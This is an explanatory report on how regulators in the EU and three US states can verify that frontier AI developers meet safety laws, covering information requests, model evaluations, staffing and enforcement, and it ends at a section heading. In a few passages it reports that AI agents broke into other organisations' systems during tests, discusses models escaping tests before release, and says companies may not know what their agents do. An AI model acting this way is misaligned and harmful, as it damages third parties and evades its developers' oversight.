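# Can regulators verify that frontier AI developers meet legal safety requirements?

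## What the safety laws require and what it takes to check them

Frontier AI safety laws set minimum duties for companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. California enacted a law in September 2025, New York finalized one in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Companies covered by these laws must assess whether a model could contribute to very large harms, such as a biological weapons attack, and disclose part of what they find. Most of the facts that determine whether a company has complied (which tests it ran, how it secured the model, who approved the release) arise inside the company, so the authorities enforcing the laws need some way to learn them.

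*California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A framework might include a promise to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that exceeds a stated threshold until certain safeguards are working. Anyone can read that promise, but to confirm that the company kept it, a regulator would need the test plan and raw results, proof that the version tested was the version released, a dated record of the release decision, and evidence that the safeguards were running when the model was released. If the company first used the model internally, which the framework must also address, there may be no public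 event to prompt a check. Even complete records would not settle whether the test was good enough to find the danger.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

In the three state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training that modifies the model. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California set these thresholds first. New York adopted them in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois adopted them in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence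 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three states also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

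The European law is broader. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. The European Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties.

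Outsiders can only estimate how much computing went into a model, so a regulator must either check whether a company falls above or below these thresholds or take the company's word for it. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and lists "external verifiability" among the factors the department must consider.

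| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models; extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | All providers: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content. Systemic risk: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, adequate cybersecurity | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
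| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); fuller duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Publish and follow a framework; transparency report for each new model; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; no materially false statements; whistleblower protections | Attorney General, by civil action; the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
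| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, without whistleblower protections; framework must go into detail; ownership disclosure statement | Attorney General, by civil action; an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) administers the law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
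| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, with an ownership disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Attorney General, by civil action; the state emergency management agency receives reports | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The European fine ceiling comes from Article 101 of the AI Act. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most other parts of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a one-year grace period in which new models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or access to a model until August 2026. A later amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus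 on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category from general-purpose models.

The amendment that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 gave the DFS office power to write rules, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state to impose duties of this breadth and the first to mandate outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its disclosure statement and whistleblower provisions take effect in 2027 and its framework and audit requirements in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so nobody can breach an Illinois framework before 2028. Connecticut has adopted comparable whistleblower protections at the same thresholds, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini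 notes.

For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million under the European law and $1 million per violation in California. The three state laws' civil penalties for breaching the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that uses investors' money to train a 10²⁶-operation model must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

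### Duties to publish, to keep a commitment and to reach a standard

For a regulator, the useful way to sort these duties is by the evidence that would settle whether a company has met them.

Duties to publish are the easiest to check. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model must put a transparency report on its website with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A journalist or a competitor can check this as well as the Attorney General can. The AI Act places a similar duty on every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a published summary of the training content among the requirements, alongside technical documentation and a copyright policy.

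Even here the public sees only part of the material, because the state laws let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Readers can confirm that a summary exists but cannot tell from it alone whether it matches the assessment.

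Some duties require a company to keep its own commitments. All three state laws penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". To check compliance, the regulator has to compare the published framework with the company's private conduct, using internal records such as test logs, access lists, minutes and messages. Incident reporting raises the same problem. If Cal OES receives no reports in a year, there may have been no incidents, or a developer may have failed to report one, and the agency does not hold the files it would need to tell which.

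How strictly a commitment binds a company depends on its wording, which the company chooses. A regulator can check a company's records against a framework that names the test, the threshold and the consequence, but can check almost nothing against a promise of "appropriate testing". SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten, which may produce frameworks that are easier to check. Neither law sets how strict the thresholds must be. A separate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the DFS office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Its sponsor, who also sponsored the RAISE amendment, seems to regard the present law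 as incomplete on this point.

Most legal duties to meet a safety standard come from European law. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Even if the AI Office obtained every security record a provider holds, it would still have to decide whether the protection was adequate, which depends on who is likely to attack, what they can do and what a competent company would have built against them. That judgment requires people with the expertise to make it as well as the records, and two qualified engineers could still disagree after reading the same file.

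A single test can fall under all of these duties. When a company evaluates a model for biological risk, a reader can check that the company published a summary of the result. An inspector with access to the logs can check that the company ran the evaluation its framework describes. Only a specialist can judge whether that evaluation would have detected a dangerous model.

### The Code of Practice

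The EU has tried to make its standards easier to apply by spelling them out in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that the Commission released in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

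Under Article 55, a provider may rely on such a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". For companies that signed the Code, much of the AI Office's task is therefore to check whether they carried out its measures, while for companies outside the Code, officials must first decide whether the company's own method is adequate.

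Most of the leading Western developers have signed the EU's AI code. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, while Meta had announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's list showed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic but still not Meta, with a note that new signatures may take time to appear. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

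### What counts as verification

Verification means establishing whether a developer has met a duty, using evidence that the developer does not wholly control. The developer will usually have some control, because nearly every record of how a company built a model originates inside that company. A log file is much stronger evidence when an outsider chose which logs to inspect, or can compare them with a cloud provider's bills, an engineer's testimony or a test the outsider ran on the same model. A report that the company selected, edited and sent is weak evidence, even if it is long and polished.

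*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, makes a similar distinction. It contrasts the independent audit in Illinois with earlier laws, which it describes as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose their own risk management. The Illinois act also uses "verification" more loosely, requiring developers to supply their summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". A standard format makes it easier to compare a company's claims with another's or with its own from the previous year, and an inconsistency may give a regulator a reason to ask questions. But the developer still writes every figure, and the format provides no outside evidence that any of them is right.

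Monitoring, model evaluation and enforcement are easily confused with verification. Monitoring means continually collecting signals such as incident reports, press coverage or user complaints. It can help an agency decide where to look without establishing that anyone broke a rule. Model evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. The results describe the model, but the legal duties fall on the company. A developer can breach its framework by skipping a promised test even if the model turns out to be harmless, or carry out every promised step and still release something dangerous. Enforcement follows a finding and can take the form of an order, a fine or, in the American states, a lawsuit by the Attorney General. An agency that can impose large fines but cannot verify compliance can punish only the breaches it learns about in other ways.

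### Mistaken, careless and deceptive developers

Companies fail to meet duties for different reasons, and the reason affects which evidence will expose the failure. The state laws distinguish between some of these reasons. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework, but they exempt a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption covers a developer that reasonably believed a false statement, but not one that knew it was false or believed it without reasonable grounds.

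Suppose a developer mistakenly reports that only a small team can copy its unreleased model. It did the checks its framework calls for but missed a flaw in its access system. It will hand over honest and complete records, but they contain the same error as the report. An outside security test is more likely to find the flaw than another request for documents.

A careless developer might never carry out the quarterly access reviews that its framework promises, and its compliance staff might write their report from the plan instead of from results. A regulator that asked for the last four reviews would probably discover the failure at once, because the developer would have none to send.

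A deceptive developer knows that outsiders have had access and leaves it out. It can answer the same request with a set of reviews that omits the damaging one or, at worst, with documents its staff wrote to satisfy it. Evidence against the developer has to come from sources its managers cannot edit, such as the account of an employee who saw the original review, another company's records, or the findings of an examiner who can enter the system without notice.

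The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework by honest mistake is still liable for the breach. The penalty clauses scale the fine to the severity of the violation and do not mention intent. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, whether the developer was mistaken, careless or deceptive. The Attorney General may not know which at the start of a case, since the developer would have claimed to be in compliance in all three situations.

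## What regulators may legally demand, test and order

The EU's AI Office has the most detailed investigative powers of any body that enforces frontier AI safety laws. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand a developer's records, test its models and require changes to them. These powers formally belong to the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The American states rely mostly on the general investigative powers of their attorneys general.

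### Demanding documents and answers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. That could include raw test results, access logs or the messages in which managers approved a release. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for any error in it.

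The company still searches its own files, so if the Commission asks it to describe its testing for biological risk, staff can choose what to describe. But if the Commission asks for every result of a named test on a named version of the model between two dates, leaving out a file makes the answer incomplete, and the Commission can fine the company for that. Officials can be this precise only if they already know roughly which tests the company runs.

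The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, may supply some of that knowledge. Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. At least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The alert must include facts and reasons, and the Commission may respond with any of its investigative powers but need not. The panel cannot question a company itself, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information if it shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work.

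The AI Office said in an official FAQ that it prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for an older model may not yet be a breach.

### Testing the model

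*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

The Act mentions access through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends questions to a model, and through other technical means "including source code". The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission may demand a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), access to the infrastructure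 that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have, and the provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The level of access affects what testers can find. A customer usually sees only the answers that get past a company's safeguards, and a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may still contain the knowledge. Testers who have the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. The procedural rules also let the Commission require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's tests. With those logs, the provider could learn the test questions and adjust the model to perform well on them.

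Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a provider, and any contract between them over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This leniency may be unavoidable because developers pay for much of the testing in the field. The provider can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

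An evaluation still can't show whether a company met some of its duties. For example, if the AI Office gains full access to a model in November, its experts can run a promised biological-risk test themselves. But they need the company's dated records, or someone who was there, to learn whether the company ran the test in March, before the release.

### Ordering changes and imposing fines

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with certain obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end a case by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal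 finding that it broke the law.

Article 93 appears to leave a gap. It lets the Commission order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. This power does not expressly extend to Article 55, which contains the safety and cybersecurity duties for the most capable models. If a provider's cybersecurity were inadequate, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. But unless an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission apparently could not order the provider to fix the problem, though it could restrict or withdraw the model.

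*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of turnover, but only for intentional or negligent conduct. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading reply or refuses to open a model for evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or refusing access, but the published article contains no such ceiling. A company therefore gains little by openly refusing to cooperate, since the refusal carries the same maximum fine as the breach it may be hiding and is much easier to prove. A selective answer is less risky because the Commission must first discover the omission.

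Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company may see documents in the file, with protections for business secrets. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

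In an emergency, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. It must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Officials would still need some evidence, and the developer might hold most of it.

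### Interviews, premises and "simple" requests

The AI Office has no express power to interview a developer's staff or enter its premises when it checks compliance with the rules for general-purpose models. Neither power appears in Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act or in the procedural rules.

Some accounts suggest otherwise because the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave the AI Office both powers for supervising certain AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A chatbot app is a system, and the model that generates its answers is a component of it. The new inspection powers, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, cover only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to recitals in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these are mainly systems that a company builds on its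 own model or on one from the same corporate group, along with systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The provider must answer | The company may ignore a "simple" request, but any reply must be correct; the AI Office can also ask by formal decision |
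| Questions to staff | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU; a national court may have to authorise it |
| Orders to preserve records | No express power | Yes |
| Technical access | API, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Access to the system and explanations of it |

The AI Office could therefore enter a developer's European office to check whether its chatbot tells users that they are talking to an AI, but not to check whether the company had tested the underlying model for biological risk. If inspectors found a document about model testing during a lawful visit, they might be able to use it, since Article 75a limits the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the model rules. The power to enter applies only within the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research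 in the United States.

The lack of a power to make companies preserve records may be as serious as the lack of a power to conduct interviews. If the Commission requested information about a release decision, the company would have to supply the records it held. But Article 91 gives the Commission no separate power to order the company beforehand to keep the messages of the people involved.

For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request. The negotiators added this exemption on purpose. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a draft by the EU's member states had already exempted companies from answering simple requests. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider has to answer any request it receives under that article, whatever the request is titled.

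### The first requests, August to November 2026

The AI Office headed its first formal requests to model providers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The heading quickly caused confusion, because Article 75a uses the same phrase for requests that recipients are free not to answer. Mondaq, a site that carries legal briefings, calls the AI Office's requests legally binding. That is the better reading, because they went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned their duties under the model rules.

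Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

The requests came in two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

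During tests in the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. At the end of July, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to Euronews' account as retold by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

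By 9 November the largest companies had answered the questions about testing and monitoring, and the AI Office was analysing their replies, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It is unclear from her remark whether all of the 30 or more companies in the copyright group had answered.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

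Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Article 91 can compel a company to disclose what it knows, but a truthful answer will omit any incident that nobody at the company has noticed.

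The Commission has publicly described only requests for information so far. Virkkunen said that these always come first and that formal investigations may follow. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter from The Future Society and other civil-society groups urges EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides some precedent for a gradual start. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases under the act led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph.

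### Models that escape before release

The incidents have raised the question of how early in a model's development the Act applies. If an unreleased model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, its developer may be able to argue that the model was still a research project, so the Act didn't cover it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the dispute in October.

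The argument against the Commission starts with the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", in the version published by the Future of Life Institute. Lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the Act does not cover testing. Their reading has a practical rationale, since developers would otherwise have a heavy duty to document and assess the many experimental models they never release.

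The argument for the Commission relies on other parts of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. A duty to deal with risks from development would mean little if it covered nothing that happened before release. Article 52 also supports the argument, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk, and it can learn this during training. The Commission has also acted as though the incidents fall within its remit. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies always have to report incidents, and the AI Office put formal questions to both developers about the incidents.

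The strength of each argument probably depends on whether and when the developer released the model in the EU. If the escaped model was already on sale there and the developer was retesting it, the research exclusion hardly helps the developer, because the exclusion ends when the model reaches the market. If the developer released the model a month after the escape, the Commission could reasonably ask for the records of the earlier test, because they could help show whether the company assessed the risks of the product it later sold. The Commission's position is weakest if the developer never releases the model in the EU. A company could then run a dangerous model on its own servers and have to tell the AI Office very little about it.

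Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it would need a case to do so. A company that answers the AI Office's questions without challenging them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the first requests, would not bring one. A ruling would most likely come after a developer challenges a fine.

### Access to Mythos and to OpenAI's models

The Commission sought access to two new models in spring 2026, before it had any power to compel developers to provide it. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model focused on cybersecurity. By then, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments, but still had no access to it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described both sets of talks at a press briefing covered in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI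 and Anthropic*.

OpenAI had approached the Commission on its own initiative. Regnier said there were "good exchanges" with Anthropic, but the talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. He did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether the Commission had formally requested access to Mythos. Anthropic had limited the model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies under its Project Glasswing programme. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, also by agreement with the company.

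Neither case had produced a working arrangement at the time of the briefing. The Commission had OpenAI's offer but had not decided whether the model should go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or another department. Regnier gave no details of how officials would protect it. A regulator that holds a powerful hacking model becomes a target, so a developer may have a legitimate reason to ask about security before it agrees.

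Both negotiations depended on consent, because the powers to compel access began only on 2 August. To test Mythos against Anthropic's wishes today, the Commission would have to take several steps.

To evaluate an Anthropic model, the AI Office would first have to show that the EU AI Act covered it. Under the Act, a company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A limited release to partners could meet that test if some of them used the model in the EU, but probably would not if all of them were elsewhere. The AI Office would also need a ground for the evaluation, either that it had asked for documents and found them insufficient or that it was investigating a systemic risk. It would have to consult the AI Board, and the Commission would then adopt a decision specifying the type of access,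 the conditions and a deadline. Anthropic could ask for more time. If Anthropic missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it after sending preliminary findings and hearing its reply.

The rules set no overall time limit. A determined Commission could probably finish the early steps in weeks, but a dispute over a fine could outlast the commercial life of the model. The power is therefore likely to be most useful in giving developers more reason to offer a supervised test early, on terms they can negotiate, because they know the Commission can eventually demand the weights.

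A voluntary arrangement has disadvantages for verification because the developer may choose which version is tested, when, and with how much access, and may be able to withdraw if the results are unwelcome. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission makes those choices.

### State attorneys general and the New York office

No American state law gives a regulator an express right to a model's weights. SB 53 gives the California Attorney General no investigative powers beyond those in general state law.

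The head of a California state department, including the Attorney General, can subpoena documents and testimony during an investigation, before any lawsuit, under sections 11180 and following of the California Government Code. An investigator can question an engineer under oath about who approved a release, which the AI Office cannot do under the EU's model rules. If a company refuses to comply, the Attorney General must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The court then decides any objection from the company that the demand is irrelevant or too broad.

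After filing a lawsuit, the Attorney General can use civil discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. California's rules allow a party to take sworn testimony, demand documents and inspect or test physical and electronic material. In principle, that could include testing the model itself. A developer would almost certainly ask the judge to restrict access to the weights, and the judge might allow only a supervised examination by named experts. The Attorney General would need enough evidence to bring the case before discovery could begin.

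If an employee's messages suggested that a company had skipped a biological-risk test it had promised in its framework, the Attorney General could subpoena the test records and question the manager responsible. If the records were missing, the Attorney General could sue for breach of the framework. SB 53 does not empower the state to withdraw a model from the market, as the Commission can. The state might seek a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful business practices, but a developer could argue that SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

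New York divides oversight of frontier developers between the DFS office and the Attorney General. The office's registration work centres on the ownership disclosure statement that large developers must file. The office will learn from the statement which companies it supervises and who owns them, but little about how they test their models. The daily penalty for a missing or false statement is small for companies of this size.

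The DFS office's power to write rules may be more useful. A rule could specify how developers report incidents or which details a framework must contain, which would make later breaches easier to prove. DFS routinely examines banks and insurers and can inspect their books, but under banking and insurance laws that do not cover AI developers as such. It would need authority under the RAISE Act to examine developers in the same way, and a developer would probably challenge a rule that created inspections without that authority.

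The New York Attorney General already has subpoena powers under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business. As in California, officials can use these powers to investigate a suspected breach, but not to get regular information before they suspect one.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were already investigating the summer's incidents. Those investigations could produce sworn testimony that the AI Office cannot compel, but state confidentiality rules may limit what investigators can share with Brussels.

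### Federal pre-emption and the FTC

Congress can override these state powers by passing a federal statute, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed broad ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override many of them. It does not itself cancel any state law. That would require Congress to pass a statute, or a court to find that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

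The elections of November 2026 have made a sweeping statute harder to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The administration will need Democratic votes for any bill once the new Congress meets in January 2027. It might win some for a law that replaced the state rules with federal safety duties, but it is much less likely to win them for one that only removed the state rules. The president can still veto bills, and the court challenges do not depend on Congress. SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress or a court overrides it.

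The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has powers that do not depend on the state safety laws. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions in writing and under oath, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. If it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order for documents and oral testimony. If a company refuses to comply with the demand, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

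The FTC can act on AI safety mainly through the ban on deceptive business practices. It cannot enforce SB 53 or decide whether a developer's biological-risk tests are good enough. But if a company told customers that it tested every model before release and did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, as it has long done with broken privacy promises. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That is easier to show for a statement in a product announcement than for a technical commitment deep in a safety framework.

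Federal law also allows the FTC to share confidential material from its investigations with state law enforcement officials who certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. A California investigator could therefore obtain a sworn answer about a company's testing and compare it with what the company had told Cal OES.

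## Staff, technical skill and money

EU and state laws can give a regulator test records, sworn answers or access to a model, but the regulator then needs people who can work out what these prove. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office's safety unit had 38 people in late July 2026. That unit supervises the most capable models, and several of the companies that build them employ thousands of people.

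### What the work demands

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed all 50 tasks in a test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A specialist can learn a good deal from the report without using the model, such as whether the developer tested the version it later released, whether it switched off the safeguards before testing, and whether the model had the tools that a real attacker would give it.

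The result is also weaker than it looks. A model with a 6% chance of success at each task will fail all 50 about one time in twenty, so 50 failures don't confidently rule out a 6% success rate. The number of attempts allowed at each task matters too. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A reader who has run such tests will ask how many attempts the developer allowed.

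Rerunning the evaluation takes more people. Engineers have to rebuild the software around the model, including the prompts, the tools, the time limits and the scoring. If their result differs from the developer's, they have to find out whether the model or the set-up caused the difference. A biologist has to judge whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. If the Commission demands the model's weights, it also needs computers powerful enough to run them and secure enough to hold them.

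Judging a developer's security calls for a different background from testing its models, and even an excellent model tester may not know how to do it. An examiner would trace who can copy the model weights, check whether former employees still have access and perhaps try to break in with the company's permission.

Monitoring a training run is the most demanding task because it occupies staff until the run ends, which can take months. During that time the developer may change the data, restart from an earlier version or add a new stage of training. To learn when a dangerous ability appeared, an official would have to examine intermediate versions of the model as the company produced them. That requires people who have trained large models themselves.

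The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice for 2027, lists nearly all of these skills. It covers specialists in model evaluation, the security of model weights, large-scale training, computing infrastructure, auditing and specific risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It also includes lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. They matter to verification because the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026 about training data alone, and someone has to track deadlines, identify incomplete replies and keep records that would withstand a legal challenge.

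### How many people the AI Office has

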